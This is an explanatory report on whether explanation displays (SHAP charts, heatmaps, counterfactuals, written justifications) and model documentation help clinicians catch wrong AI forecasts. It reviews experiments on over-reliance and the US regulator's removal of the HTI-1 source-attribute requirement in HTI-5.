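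The test may have understated how well the students understood SHAP. The answer counted as correct was vague, describing a "representative importance" based on different combinations of the other values. One of the wrong answers, "The portion of the predicted risk associated with the feature", is close to how people often describe SHAP informally. The students were also 22 years old on average, and experienced doctors might do better or worse.

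Asking people to predict the model's output for a changed patient would be a more useful test. With the three-input model from earlier sections, a tester could show the SHAP chart for the patient whose forecast is 44% and ask what the forecast would be if lactate were normal. Many readers would probably subtract lactate's 20-point bar and answer 24%, but the model would forecast 14%.

Few studies have tested whether clinicians can predict what a model will do. Neither Rago and colleagues nor the teams behind the blood, heart attack, prescribing and QCancer experiments asked participants to try. There is therefore little evidence that SHAP charts or similar displays help clinicians anticipate a model's behavior, although this is the most obvious thing they could learn from sensitivity analysis.

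Clinicians can also overestimate what they have learned about a model's testing. In *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (2024), 32 physicians chose cancer treatments using the results of randomised trials and a model's predictions for the individual patient. When the two conflicted, most physicians moved towards the treatment the model favoured, often before looking at any information about its training or validation. After seeing that information, they rated the model as more reliable but were largely unable to describe how it had been validated.

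### What clinicians like

Clinicians want explanations. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, more than 87% of participants agreed it was important to know how much each input contributed. They cared significantly less about the mathematical principles behind the model. More participants strongly agreed with the statement about the model's uncertainty than with any other, but an ordinary SHAP chart does not show that uncertainty. Rago and colleagues, summarising the same research, note that participants found the charts easy to interpret, but that there was no evidence the charts increased their trust in the AI or satisfaction with it.

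Which format clinicians prefer depends heavily on what researchers put in it. In *CHiRPE*, Fong, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 28 psychiatrists, psychologists and research assistants to rate explanations from a model that predicts psychosis risk from interview transcripts. Ten physicians rated explanations of a heart disease model in the pilot study in *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines*, the source of the counterfactual statements about cholesterol in an earlier section.

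| Study | Explanation | Average rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Fong and colleagues, 28 raters | SHAP bars for single words | 2.2 |
| | SHAP colours over the transcript | 2.5 |
| | SHAP bars for whole symptoms | 3.7 |
| | Written summary of each symptom | 4.1 |
| | Symptom bars with a written summary | 4.3 |
| *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines*, 10 raters | SHAP chart for all patients | 4.5 |
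| | Counterfactual statements | 4.2 |
| | LIME | 3.1 |

SHAP has both the lowest and the highest rating in the table. A bar for a single word from a long interview means little to a psychiatrist, but cardiologists already think in terms of inputs like blood pressure and cholesterol. So a hospital can improve a SHAP display by grouping the inputs into things that clinicians recognise. The ratings do not support a general ranking of SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals, and ten raters would be too few to establish one.

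The displays that clinicians rated highly also have weaknesses that the ratings don't show. The heart disease chart that scored 4.5 describes all patients together, not the one a doctor is treating. A language model wrote the psychosis summaries from the sentences that had counted most towards the prediction, the sentences around them and a quotation from the person interviewed. The summaries read like good clinical notes, and clinicians may have rated them highly because they described the patient well. The questionnaire did not test whether they accurately described what had driven the prediction.

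Clinicians can approve of a display before they understand it. In interviews for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, cardiovascular staff strongly supported SHAP charts and praised the bars and colours for giving a quick overview. But some found the axis labels unclear, and one clinician admitted, "I don't know what a SHAP value is". Most called the chart intuitive after a brief explanation. Many also liked it because its top factors agreed with their own experience.

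Other recent studies are even smaller. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, ten clinicians compared SHAP with two other kinds of explanation for a model that predicts whether a patient with COVID-19 needs to go to hospital. Only two agreed to think aloud while using the displays, which is a good way to catch misreadings. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians rated SHAP explanations, with averages from 3.6 to 4.6 across questions. The paper says these ratings should not be taken as evidence of clinical benefit.

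The 2026 review *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer* concludes that seeing an explanation can raise clinicians' trust, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on how the software presents the explanation and how clinicians interpret it.

### Why more acceptance can mean worse judgement

A simple calculation shows how much harm or good extra weight can do, depending on whether the doctor or the model is the better judge. Suppose that a doctor and a model both estimate a quantity, such as the amount of blood an operation will require. Neither tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are unrelated. If the doctor's average squared error alone is 1, the model's is m, and the doctor gives the model's advice a weight of w, the average squared error of the final estimate is:

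error = (1 − w)² + w² × m

The table applies this to weights of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, roughly the averages for the three displays in the blood experiment. The values of m are invented.

| Model's squared error (m) | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.6 | Weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (model much better than the doctor) | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 1 (equally good) | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| 4 (model much worse) | 1.25 | 1.60 | 2.05 |

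With an excellent model, the more persuasive display cuts the error by about a third. With a model as good as the doctor, it makes the final estimate slightly worse. With a poor model, even a weight of 0.5 makes the doctor's estimate less accurate than it would be with no advice, and the most persuasive display doubles the doctor's original error. Clinicians would have accepted the advice to the same degree in all three rows, and might have reported the same trust and satisfaction.

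Experiments that measure how far clinicians move toward a good model's estimate can also overstate the benefit in practice. After the GPs saw QCancer's estimates, the average gap between their estimates and QCancer's fell from 16.5 to 6.4 percentage points. But the written cases contained only medical information that QCancer uses, so the GPs had no additional information about the patients. In a real consultation, a GP may notice that a patient looks much more ill than last month, and may be right to stay further from QCancer's estimate.

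An explanation can improve on this only by helping clinicians give more weight to good advice than to bad. To test whether it does, researchers need some cases with wrong advice and a reliable way to identify them. Panigutti and colleagues used only correct predictions, and the doses in Nagendran and colleagues' experiment had no agreed right answer. A higher average weight of advice in either experiment would therefore fit better judgement and simple persuasion equally well.

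## Do these displays help clinicians notice a wrong forecast?

To find out, researchers need to show clinicians model outputs known to be wrong, and compare those who see only the output with those who also see an explanation. In an experiment published in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't supply the blood with enough oxygen. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lasting narrowing of the airways) was a cause. In some cases a sound model scored each condition, and in others a deliberately biased model did. One biased model, for example, gave everyone aged 80 or over a high score for pneumonia. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps, which colour the parts of the chest X-ray that most influenced a score.

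The clinicians were right 73% of the time without any model. The table shows the change in their accuracy from that baseline, in percentage points.

| | Scores only | Scores and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Sound model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Accuracy was higher with heatmaps for both the sound model and the biased one. This is the pattern to hope for, because heatmaps that only made the scores more persuasive would have raised accuracy with the sound model but lowered it further with the biased one. But the difference with the biased model was only 2.3 points before rounding, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The heatmaps may have lowered accuracy slightly, or they may have prevented more than half of the loss the biased model caused. Even if the true figure is 2.3, clinicians with heatmaps still lost about four-fifths as much accuracy as those without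 them.

We can also learn little from this result about SHAP charts or counterfactuals. A heatmap shows where on an image the model found something, but not what it found. If the model wrongly reports pneumonia and the heatmap colours the lungs, the heatmap gives a doctor no reason to object.

### Moles and rashes

Xu, Hu and colleagues found the pattern of pure persuasion among laypeople in a study that Nature Medicine published in August 2026. Their preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), describes how 623 people without medical training each judged whether the moles in 12 photographs were harmless or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. A model's answer was right for ten of the photographs and wrong for two. Some participants saw only the answer and the model's confidence in it. Others also saw a heatmap, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a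 written justification by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Display | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With written justification | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Displays that helped more when the model was right also did more harm when it was wrong. Over all 12 photographs, the written justification still produced the largest gain, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the answer alone, because the model was right five times out of six. If people reacted the same way to a weaker model, the justification would be worse than the answer alone when the model was right less than about 58% of the time.

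In a harder task from the same study, 153 primary care physicians typed their three most likely diagnoses for each photograph. The model was right about 79% of the time, and with its help the share of correct first diagnoses rose from 11.5% to about 33%. The bare answer raised it by 25.8 points and the written justification by 17.7, though the difference between the two could be due to chance. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the same two figures for the published version. When the model was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed with any of the displays.

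Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians resisted the model's errors. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu suggests that clinicians tend to form their own view first and then use what they know to judge the AI's answer. That may be true, but the accuracy figures are weak evidence for it, because physicians who are right 11.5% of the time have little accuracy to lose. If that rate also held for the photographs the model got wrong, physicians would correctly diagnose only 11 or 12 of every 100 before seeing the model's answer. A physician who replaced a wrong diagnosis with the model's different wrong one would have followed bad advice, but their accuracy would not have changed.

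The study's measure of deference has a similar flaw. It counts people as deferential if they gave correct answers only for photographs that the model also got right. But a physician with 11.5% accuracy who ignored the model would still have a 78% chance (0.885 × 0.885) of getting two photographs wrong that the model also got wrong. Xu and colleagues found that deferential participants had been less accurate to begin with, and this calculation suggests that the measure itself produces part of that link. More persuasive evidence comes from 320 medical students who did the same task and relied on the model more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong.

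The written justifications did help physicians judge when their own diagnoses were likely to be right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with the justifications and 0.08 without the model, and the benefit remained when the model was wrong. A physician who knows which diagnoses are uncertain can order a test or ask a dermatologist. Among laypeople, the justifications made confidence a poorer guide to accuracy when the model was wrong.

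### Estimating the age of a fetus

Averages can also hide opposite effects on different clinicians. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked nine sonographers and one doctor training in obstetrics to estimate the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head. Each judged 65 images without help from the model, 65 with its estimate, and 65 with both the estimate and an explanation, with at least a day between stages. The explanation highlighted parts of the image and showed similar parts of earlier scans for which the age of the fetus was known.

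Participants' average error was 23.5 days without the model, 15.7 with its estimates and 14.3 with explanations added. The improvement from adding explanations could easily be due to chance. Six of the ten participants became more accurate with explanations, by up to 7.1 days, and four became less accurate, by up to 4.6. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% of images. Another's fell from 97% to 69%, and that participant wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought".

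Nothing the researchers recorded beforehand, including age, experience and attitude to AI, predicted who would benefit. Afterwards, the participants who had found the explanations helpful tended to be those who had improved (the correlation between helpfulness and the change in error was −0.74). A hospital could therefore learn something by asking staff after a trial, but it couldn't use this information to choose the right staff in advance.

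Nicolson and colleagues also needed a way to define a wrong estimate when hardly any estimate is exactly right. They compared the model with the participant's own first estimate:

- Reliance is appropriate if the participant moves towards a model that is closer to the truth, or does not move towards one that is further away.
- It is over-reliance to move towards a model that is further from the truth.
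- It is under-reliance not to move towards a model that is closer.

Suppose a fetus is 24 weeks old and a sonographer first estimates 20 weeks. If the model predicts 26, the sonographer should move towards it. If it predicts 30, doing so counts as over-reliance, even if the sonographer settles on 24, the correct age. The definition depends on whether the model's prediction was closer to the truth than the sonographer's first estimate, not on whether the final estimate improved. It works for quantities with a known true value, but one patient's true risk of sepsis is never known.

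By this measure, reliance was appropriate for 65.8% of images without explanations and 69.2% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The participants' larger fault was relying on the model too little. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so someone who always copied it would have had a smaller error than the group's average at every stage. Sonographers normally measure the fetus instead of judging its age by eye, so nobody in the study was an expert at this task. The result may not apply to clinicians who are better at the task than the model.

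### Counterfactuals, formulas and SHAP plots

The explanations described so far were mostly pictures and text. Fewer experiments have tested displays closer to sensitivity analysis, and those were smaller or did not involve clinicians.

The most encouraging result comes from Min Hun Lee and Chong Jun Chew (2023), who asked seven therapists and ten laypeople to judge how well stroke survivors performed exercises. They saw a model's assessment with either its most important measurements of the movement or a counterfactual, which described how the movement would have to differ for the assessment to change. Both groups followed wrong assessments too often, but counterfactuals reduced over-reliance by 21%. When the model was wrong, the therapists' F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 100, dropped by 8.6 points with important measurements and by 2.8 with counterfactuals. The laypeople's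 score dropped by 18.0 and 14.0 points, respectively.

A counterfactual may work better because it gives the therapist something to check. If the display shows that a movement would have counted as normal if the patient had lifted the arm higher, the therapist can look at whether the arm was low. Similarly, a nurse who reads "this alert would clear with a normal lactate" knows to check one blood result, although lactate can't be checked by watching the patient. Seven therapists are too few to establish how large the benefit is.

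A much larger study of laypeople is less encouraging. In a series of experiments by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model was a simple weighted sum, and only some participants could see its weights. Those who saw a formula with few inputs were better at predicting the model's output, but they did not follow it more closely. People who could see the weights were also worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, such as its price for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The researchers suggest that the extra information distracted people from how unusual the apartment was.

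Participants with the short formula understood the model better but were no better at catching its errors. A clinician who can work out why a score is high may still fail to notice that the patient is unusual. Clinicians might react differently, though, because they know far more about patients than most people know about apartment prices.

Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, tested whether clinicians could recognise a model that behaved strangely. They trained pairs of boosted-tree models to predict ten-year survival after treatment for prostate cancer. Only one model in each pair had to obey nine rules drawn from a survey of clinicians, such as that a more advanced tumour never improves the forecast. Six clinicians watched a ten-minute video on how to read SHAP bar plots and answered test questions on it. Each then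 compared the two models' plots for 36 patients, 216 in total, and chose the plot that seemed to show the better prediction.

The more the two plots differed, the more likely the clinicians were to choose the rule-abiding model. Each additional unit of difference, measured as the sum of the gaps between the two models' SHAP values, multiplied the odds of that choice by about 1.34 (p = 0.031). This is some evidence that trained clinicians can use SHAP plots to find medically implausible behaviour.

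This study does not show that clinicians can find a wrong forecast. The researchers chose a setting where both kinds of model were about equally accurate on average, and they did not score the clinicians on whether the chosen model was right about the patient. The clinicians also saw two plots side by side, while a nurse responding to an alert has no second plot to compare. The method would suit a hospital committee choosing between two versions of a model better than staff on a ward.

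### Wrong advice about treatment

Maia Jacobs and colleagues (2021) asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for patients described in written cases, sometimes showing them a recommended drug and one of several kinds of explanation. A choice counted as correct if it matched the consensus of expert psychopharmacologists. The recommendations did not reliably improve the clinicians' choices overall. When a recommendation was wrong and came with a brief, easily understood explanation, clinicians chose less accurately than they did with no advice. Designers often recommend the simplest displays for busy staff, but this result is a reason not to judge a display by how quickly people can read it.

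In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024), 19 intensive care physicians prescribed fluid and a vasopressor for simulated patients with sepsis while a device recorded where they looked. After examining a mannequin and reviewing the patient's data, the physicians saw a safe or unsafe AI recommendation with four kinds of explanation. They looked longer at the unsafe recommendations than at the safe ones, so they had apparently noticed something odd, but they did not look appreciably longer at the explanations that came with the unsafe ones. They seem to have judged the dose against what they knew about the patient, without searching the model's reasons for the fault.

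### Hiding the doubtful scores

If explanations can't reliably expose a wrong forecast, software might instead withhold forecasts rated unreliable, an approach called selective prediction. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians and the same three causes of respiratory failure. Each clinician judged three cases alone and then six with a model's scores but no explanations. About half the clinicians saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of scores that the researchers knew were mostly wrong. The table covers only the conditions for which the model was mostly wrong.

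| | Correct diagnoses | Patients with the condition whom clinicians missed | Patients without it whom clinicians diagnosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 66% | 39% | 27% |
| Wrong scores shown | 56% | 44% | 43% |
| Wrong scores withheld | 64% | 46% | 21% |

Withholding the wrong scores restored nearly all the lost accuracy. Clinicians made fewer false diagnoses than they had without the model, but missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, an increase that could be due to chance. Missed treatments, such as a patient with pneumonia getting no antibiotics, rose more, by 35% in relative terms, and that increase was statistically reliable.

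Jabbour and colleagues had required these clinicians to confirm that they understood what a withheld score meant. Some may still have taken it as a sign that the patient did not have the condition. The scores still on the screen may also have drawn attention to the other conditions. The clinicians rated cases as slightly harder when the model deferred, and the researchers suggest this prompted a slower kind of reasoning that can lead to more errors. The study can't separate these explanations. The clinicians also always saw the cases without a model first, so tiredness or practice might explain part of the change.

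The effect matters for any display that sometimes goes blank. The fictional deterioration score from an earlier section gives no forecast if blood pressure is missing, and a nurse could read the blank as reassurance. A message such as "no forecast: blood pressure missing, assess as usual" might prevent this, but it would need its own test. Real software would also identify wrong scores less accurately than the researchers did. They chose which scores to hide by comparing them with the true diagnoses, and deliberately added a few mistakes.

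### Why an explanation can fail to expose an error

The wider literature is divided too. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, the 2026 scoping review, found 53 studies on explanations or communicating uncertainty. In 38 of them, displays such as heatmaps, similar cases or confidence scores improved accuracy or made the output easier to interpret. In 22, including some of those 38, the format mattered, and some formats added mental effort or encouraged over-reliance. The review also describes a study in which researchers varied whether the advice was correct, and explanations helped clinicians accept good advice and reject bad advice. So explanations can improve appropriate reliance, but it is harder to work out when they do.

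One obstacle is that an explanation can be true and still support a wrong conclusion. In the skin study, GPT-4V wrote its justification after receiving the model's diagnosis, so the justification supported that diagnosis even when the diagnosis was wrong. When the model classified a harmless but irregular mole as melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4V rarely invented features in these justifications. It applied the criteria for melanoma to features that were ambiguous or only partly present, and a layperson who looked at the mole again would probably see what the text described.

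A SHAP chart can mislead in the same way even when it is calculated correctly. A recent seizure can briefly raise a patient's lactate, and the chart for the three-input model would show the same bar for that patient as for one whose lactate is high because of sepsis. The chart can help a doctor who knows about the seizure discount the alert, but it gives a doctor who doesn't know a good medical reason to believe it. If the forecast is wrong because the model lacks an important input, such as new confusion, the chart will not show that the input is missing.

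Explanations can also add confidence that the results don't justify. Participants in the ultrasound study rated their confidence at 3.18 out of 5 when working alone, 3.33 with the model's estimates and 3.39 with explanations, but adding explanations brought no reliable gain in accuracy or appropriate reliance. Nicolson and colleagues note that some participants may have grown more confident because they were doing the task for a third time. Among the primary care physicians, confidence rose reliably only with heatmaps and written justifications, while accuracy rose most with the model's answer alone.

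A third possibility is that explanations overload people, and the main evidence for this comes from the apartment experiments. None of the ultrasound participants had used heatmaps to analyse images before, and one called the explanations "very confusing". But they took about as long per image with explanations as without, and nobody measured their mental effort. Overload and persuasion also call for opposite remedies. Shorter explanations would reduce overload, but in Jacobs and colleagues' experiment it was the brief explanations that made wrong advice more harmful.

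### Does a first judgement protect clinicians?

A clinician who has already made a diagnosis has something to compare with the model's answer. In the skin study, half the participants gave their own diagnosis before seeing the model's, and half saw the model's first. Among physicians who received written justifications, the share counted as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the model came first. Among laypeople it was 8.4 points higher on average, a difference that could be due to chance. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* therefore describes the order of presentation as a weak point in physicians' resistance to errors, and Zewe's article proposes that software require users to enter their own diagnosis first.

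The case for having clinicians decide before they see the model's answer is plausible but not yet strong. The measure of deference counts many physicians as deferring when they merely found the photographs difficult. The final accuracy of the two groups did not differ reliably. For physicians, the estimated difference was 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 9 points in one direction to 5 in the other. Participants who saw the model's answer first also had a second chance to decide after the software had hidden it, which may have undone some of its influence. Few systems in hospitals offer this.

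A cancer calculator that a doctor chooses to open could easily require the doctor to record a judgement first. This would be much harder with a deterioration alert, which shows the nurse a high score before the nurse has thought about the patient. A hospital could ask nurses to record their level of concern at every routine check, but that would take time from every patient to improve the response to a few. Experiments that measure the weight of advice usually ask for a first estimate. If making that estimate protects people from over-reliance, these experiments will underestimate over-reliance on wards where the alert comes first.

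### From written cases to wards

Researchers choose how often the model is wrong in an experiment. In the skin study, it was wrong about one photograph in six, so participants had good reason to follow it. Tuttle and colleagues found about six false alerts for every true one when they counted one score per hospital stay. A nurse who dismissed every alert would be right about six times out of seven. The hard part on such a ward is picking out the forecast that deserves action, so the danger may be that clinicians rely on the model too little. An experiment with a mostly accurate model can't show whether an explanation would help with that.

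Clinicians in experiments also have less information and less at stake than they do in practice. The physicians in the skin study had a photograph but no medical history, and couldn't touch the rash or ask how long it had been there. On a ward, they might notice more of the model's errors because they would know things the model doesn't. They would also be interrupted, have less time per patient and be responsible for the result. Nobody knows which of these differences matters most. The sepsis simulation was closer to real work than the written cases, but it involved only 19 physicians and no real patients.

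Most research does not measure what happens to patients. The scoping review classified 121 of its 140 studies of people working with AI as favourable, but the outcomes included speed and user acceptance as well as accuracy, and many of the studies were done in controlled settings. Of the 57 studies that measured trust, six measured whether that trust was justified. Only four of the 26 studies about treatment decisions defined success by patients' outcomes. Another review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), judged only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, to be at low risk of bias.

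Clinicians may not learn from experience which forecasts to distrust. The Russian news report *Doctors continued to trust mistaken AI prompts despite data on recovery* (Khusainov, 2026) describes two online experiments by Aranzazu Vinas, Fernando Blanco and Helena Matute with 223 doctors. The doctors imagined treating a rare disease with a new drug. An AI system labelled each fictional patient as more or less likely to respond, without an explanation. After each decision the doctors learned whether the patient had recovered, which is faster and more consistent feedback than most clinicians get after a sepsis alert. Many kept following the labels although the recoveries contradicted them, and in one experiment they did not recognise that the drug had no effect.

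## Do clinicians read model documentation, and does it change what they do?

A direct test would give a model card to a random half of a group of clinicians, then have the whole group judge the same patients using the model's forecasts. Some forecasts would have to be wrong in a way the card warns about. The fictional card from an earlier section warns that forecasts may be too low if nobody has measured lactate, so the cases could include a patient with a low forecast, no lactate result and clear signs of deterioration. The table gives invented results for two cards.

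| | Clinicians follow correct forecasts | Clinicians follow wrong forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| No card | 80% | 60% |
| Card that helps them spot errors | 80% | 45% |
| Card that makes them wary of everything | 65% | 45% |

Both cards reduce clinicians' acceptance of wrong forecasts by 15 percentage points, but the second also reduces their acceptance of correct forecasts by the same amount. If five in six forecasts are correct, 60 judgements will include 10 wrong forecasts and 50 correct ones, so the second card prevents 1.5 mistakes and causes 7.5. A trial that included only wrong forecasts would not show this difference between the cards.

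Such a trial would need about 170 independent judgements of wrong forecasts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 45%, and somewhat more if each clinician judged several cases. That should be feasible, since Sarah Jabbour and colleagues recruited 457 clinicians for their experiment with heatmaps.

In December 2025, ONC, the US agency that certifies health-record software, wrote that it had not encountered any published research showing that required documentation had improved how health care organisations evaluate or use AI. The QCancer experiment compared the half of its GPs who read a description of the calculator with the half who did not. Reading it made little or no difference to how far they followed the calculator's figures. But the description did not identify any kind of patient for whom the calculator might fail, so it gave the GPs no reason to trust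 some figures less than others.

### What pathologists wanted to know

For a 2019 study, Carrie Cai and colleagues interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a model's predictions about prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted to know the model's strengths and limitations, and what its developers had designed it to do best. They also asked about its tendencies, such as whether it graded borderline tumours severely or leniently, which they learn about their colleagues over the years. They wanted this information at the start, in addition to any reasons for individual predictions.

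A model card can supply most of this, though the 31 source attributes that ONC required have no separate item for a model's severity. A pathologist who knows that a model tends to overcall borderline tumours can discount a borderline result, while an overall accuracy of 90% doesn't show which results to doubt. The interviews show that pathologists can name useful information when asked, but not that a busy pathologist would look for it or would diagnose more accurately after reading it. In the cancer-treatment experiment described earlier, physicians often followed the model before looking at any information about its validation.

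### Experiments with people who are not clinicians

In a 2023 study, Ángel Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong tested descriptions of where a model succeeds and fails. The 225 participants, who were not clinicians, used a model to help them detect fake reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds. Some were also told how the model behaved on particular kinds of case. These descriptions could improve the combined accuracy of people and model by helping people notice the model's failures and by making them rely on it more where it was more accurate than they were.

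A good model card should produce this pattern, which suggests that specific warnings are more useful than general ones. Participants can recognise the kind of review or bird that a warning describes. Similarly, a nurse who knows which patients have had operations can easily apply "not tested after surgery", but "may perform less well in some populations" is harder to apply because it doesn't identify the populations.

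Anamaria Crisan and colleagues (2022) designed an interactive model card that let readers explore the documentation and try out the model itself, combining the card with a simple sensitivity analysis. Ten experts in machine learning, language processing and AI ethics took part in the design stage, and 20 analysts who used models at work but were not experts in them then evaluated the card. None of them took part as clinicians, and the study examined how they explored and interpreted the card but did not test whether it improved decisions about patients.

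A larger experiment tested the disclosure of a specific weakness. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, recruited 418 members of the British public, again not clinicians. Each saw 15 images of skin lesions, with an AI system's melanoma score, a score for how reliable the prediction was, and a heatmap. Beforehand, the researchers had randomly assigned them to one of five introductions:

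- no examples;
- two examples of confident predictions;
- two examples of unconfident predictions;
- one example of each;
- one example of each, plus a demonstration that rotating, blurring or brightening an image can greatly change the prediction although the lesion is the same.

The last introduction amounts to a sensitivity analysis that the developer ran and reported to the user. Participants rated their trust in each prediction and estimated its accuracy. The researchers compared these ratings with six measures of the system's actual performance, such as the share of correct predictions among the images each person saw.

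The demonstration had a limited effect. After adjustment for differences such as general tendency to trust AI, people who saw it differed in trust calibration from people who saw no examples on three of the six measures. Their accuracy estimates differed on four. But their trust calibration did not differ reliably from that of people who saw one example of each kind without the demonstration, so the demonstration itself may not have caused the differences. A general trust questionnaire at the end showed no effect after the same adjustment.

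On average, the particular set of 15 images explained about 31% of the variation in how well people's trust matched the system's performance, while the introduction explained about 3%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that people's experience with a system influences them more than what they read beforehand. Some of that difference may come from how the researchers measured trust calibration. If everyone rated every prediction at 80 out of 100, people whose set contained 12 correct predictions out of 15 (80%) would appear perfectly calibrated, and people whose set contained nine (60%) would be off by 20 points. The set would then explain all the variation, although nobody had learned anything from it. For raw trust, which doesn't have this problem, the set explained only about 6%.

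The participants also made no decisions about the lesions, so the experiment measured trust but not reliance. A dermatologist who is warned about blurred images could take a sharper photograph, but a layperson may not know what to do with the warning.

### The United States requirement

ONC's 2024 rule, HTI-1, brought model documentation into ordinary use nationwide. Developers had until 31 December 2024 to supply the required documentation, called source attributes, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). They had to write it in plain language but could put it behind a link. Healthcare Dive reported that developers had to give access to "a limited set of identified users", so a developer could comply even if most nurses never saw the documentation. ONC seems to have expected clinicians to seek it out, since its *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) urged them to tell their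 leaders and software developers to "show me the source attributes!"

ONC had also put a price on the benefits. It expected hospitals with better information to choose better models, and estimated that more sensitive sepsis models alone could save up to $3 billion over ten years. For that to happen:

1. Someone at the hospital had to read the source attributes.
2. That person had to be able to tell which sepsis model was more sensitive.
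3. The hospital had to be able to switch to it.
4. The better model had to lead to earlier treatment, and the earlier treatment had to save money.

The second step was doubtful from the start because ONC did not require developers to report sensitivity or any other particular measure. The third is difficult for a hospital whose sepsis model comes with its record software, because the hospital would have to buy or build a replacement model. The documents could mislead even a hospital that managed both steps, as the University of Michigan's experience with Epic's first sepsis model shows. The $3 billion was the upper end of an untested forecast, and the true savings could have been much smaller even if hospitals had read every document.

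### ONC's reasons for dropping it

On 29 December 2025, ONC proposed to abolish the source attributes, along with a requirement that developers manage the risks of their predictive tools. It gave four main reasons besides the new administration's executive orders on deregulation and AI:

- **Nobody seemed to use them.** Developers had reported that most clinical users lacked the time or technical background. ONC had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had accessed, recorded or modified a source attribute. Nor did it have public evidence that the requirement had led anyone to remove a deficient algorithm or test one on local data.
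- **The savings had not appeared.** ONC now understood that the benefits it had predicted were not being realised.
- **The rule was uneven.** It bound developers of certified software but not other companies that sold similar AI tools, and ONC lacked the authority to bind them all.
- **It slowed innovation.** Developers had described the requirements as burdensome and harmful to growth.

The final rule, HTI-5, was published on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December, except for a few provisions that follow on 1 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). ONC had proposed to drop 34 of its 60 certification criteria, but *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that it dropped 14 and revised seven. This cut was among those ONC kept.

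ONC's summary page, *HTI-5 Final Rule*, describes the rule's aim as reducing developers' burden and costs. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post critical of the change, reports that ONC's reasons for removing the source attributes were that clinicians rarely opened the documents during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. The EHR Association (2026), which represents developers of health-record software, said it was still evaluating the rule but was pleased that ONC had adopted some of its recommendations.

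ONC expects HTI-5 to produce savings with a present value of $1.55 billion. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, explains that this represents savings of $108.1 million a year forever, discounted at 7% ($108.1 million ÷ 0.07 is about $1.54 billion). The total covers all the changes in HTI-5, so the source attributes account for only part of it.

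HTI-5's estimated savings of $3 billion over ten years average $300 million a year. If the source attributes had produced even 37% of their maximum estimated benefit, they would have been worth more each year than all of those savings. The comparison is rough, since the two estimates use different methods and one covers health care costs while the other covers software developers' costs, but it shows how much it matters whether the benefits were real.

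### How good is the argument?

ONC is probably right about the bedside, where documents behind a link are unlikely to change what a nurse does about an alert. A team of physicians can receive hundreds of deterioration scores in a day, and nobody will open a document for each one. Reading about QCancer also hardly changed how GPs used it. These are better reasons for doubt than a report from developers.

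The lack of published evidence that hospitals use the documents is a much weaker argument. The source attributes had been available for a year when ONC made its proposal, and researchers would have had to obtain hospital data, analyse them and publish the results in that time. Suppose an official starts with a 50% estimate that hospitals use the documents, and thinks that, if they do, there is a 5% chance someone would have published proof within a year. Finding no proof should lower the estimate only to 48.7% (0.475 ÷ 0.975). If real use would show up in an access log 95% of the time, an empty log would lower it from 50% to about 5%.

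In the same proposal, ONC cited usage counts to argue that another requirement was no longer necessary because the function it covered was already widely used. The counts came from developers' tests in real settings. Epic's customers, for example, had used the function to reconcile 66 million medication entries. ONC gave no counts for the source attributes. The tests were from 2024, before the source attributes were available, so ONC may not have had equivalent figures, but it could have asked developers for them before deciding.

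ONC cited the same April 2025 letter from the EHR Association for both the claim that clinicians lacked time and the complaint about uneven rules. The association's members are developers who had to bear the cost of the requirement, which gave them a reason to play down any use of the documents. They are well placed to know whether customers ask about the documents, and their software could record who opens them, but the letter gives no counts that others could check.

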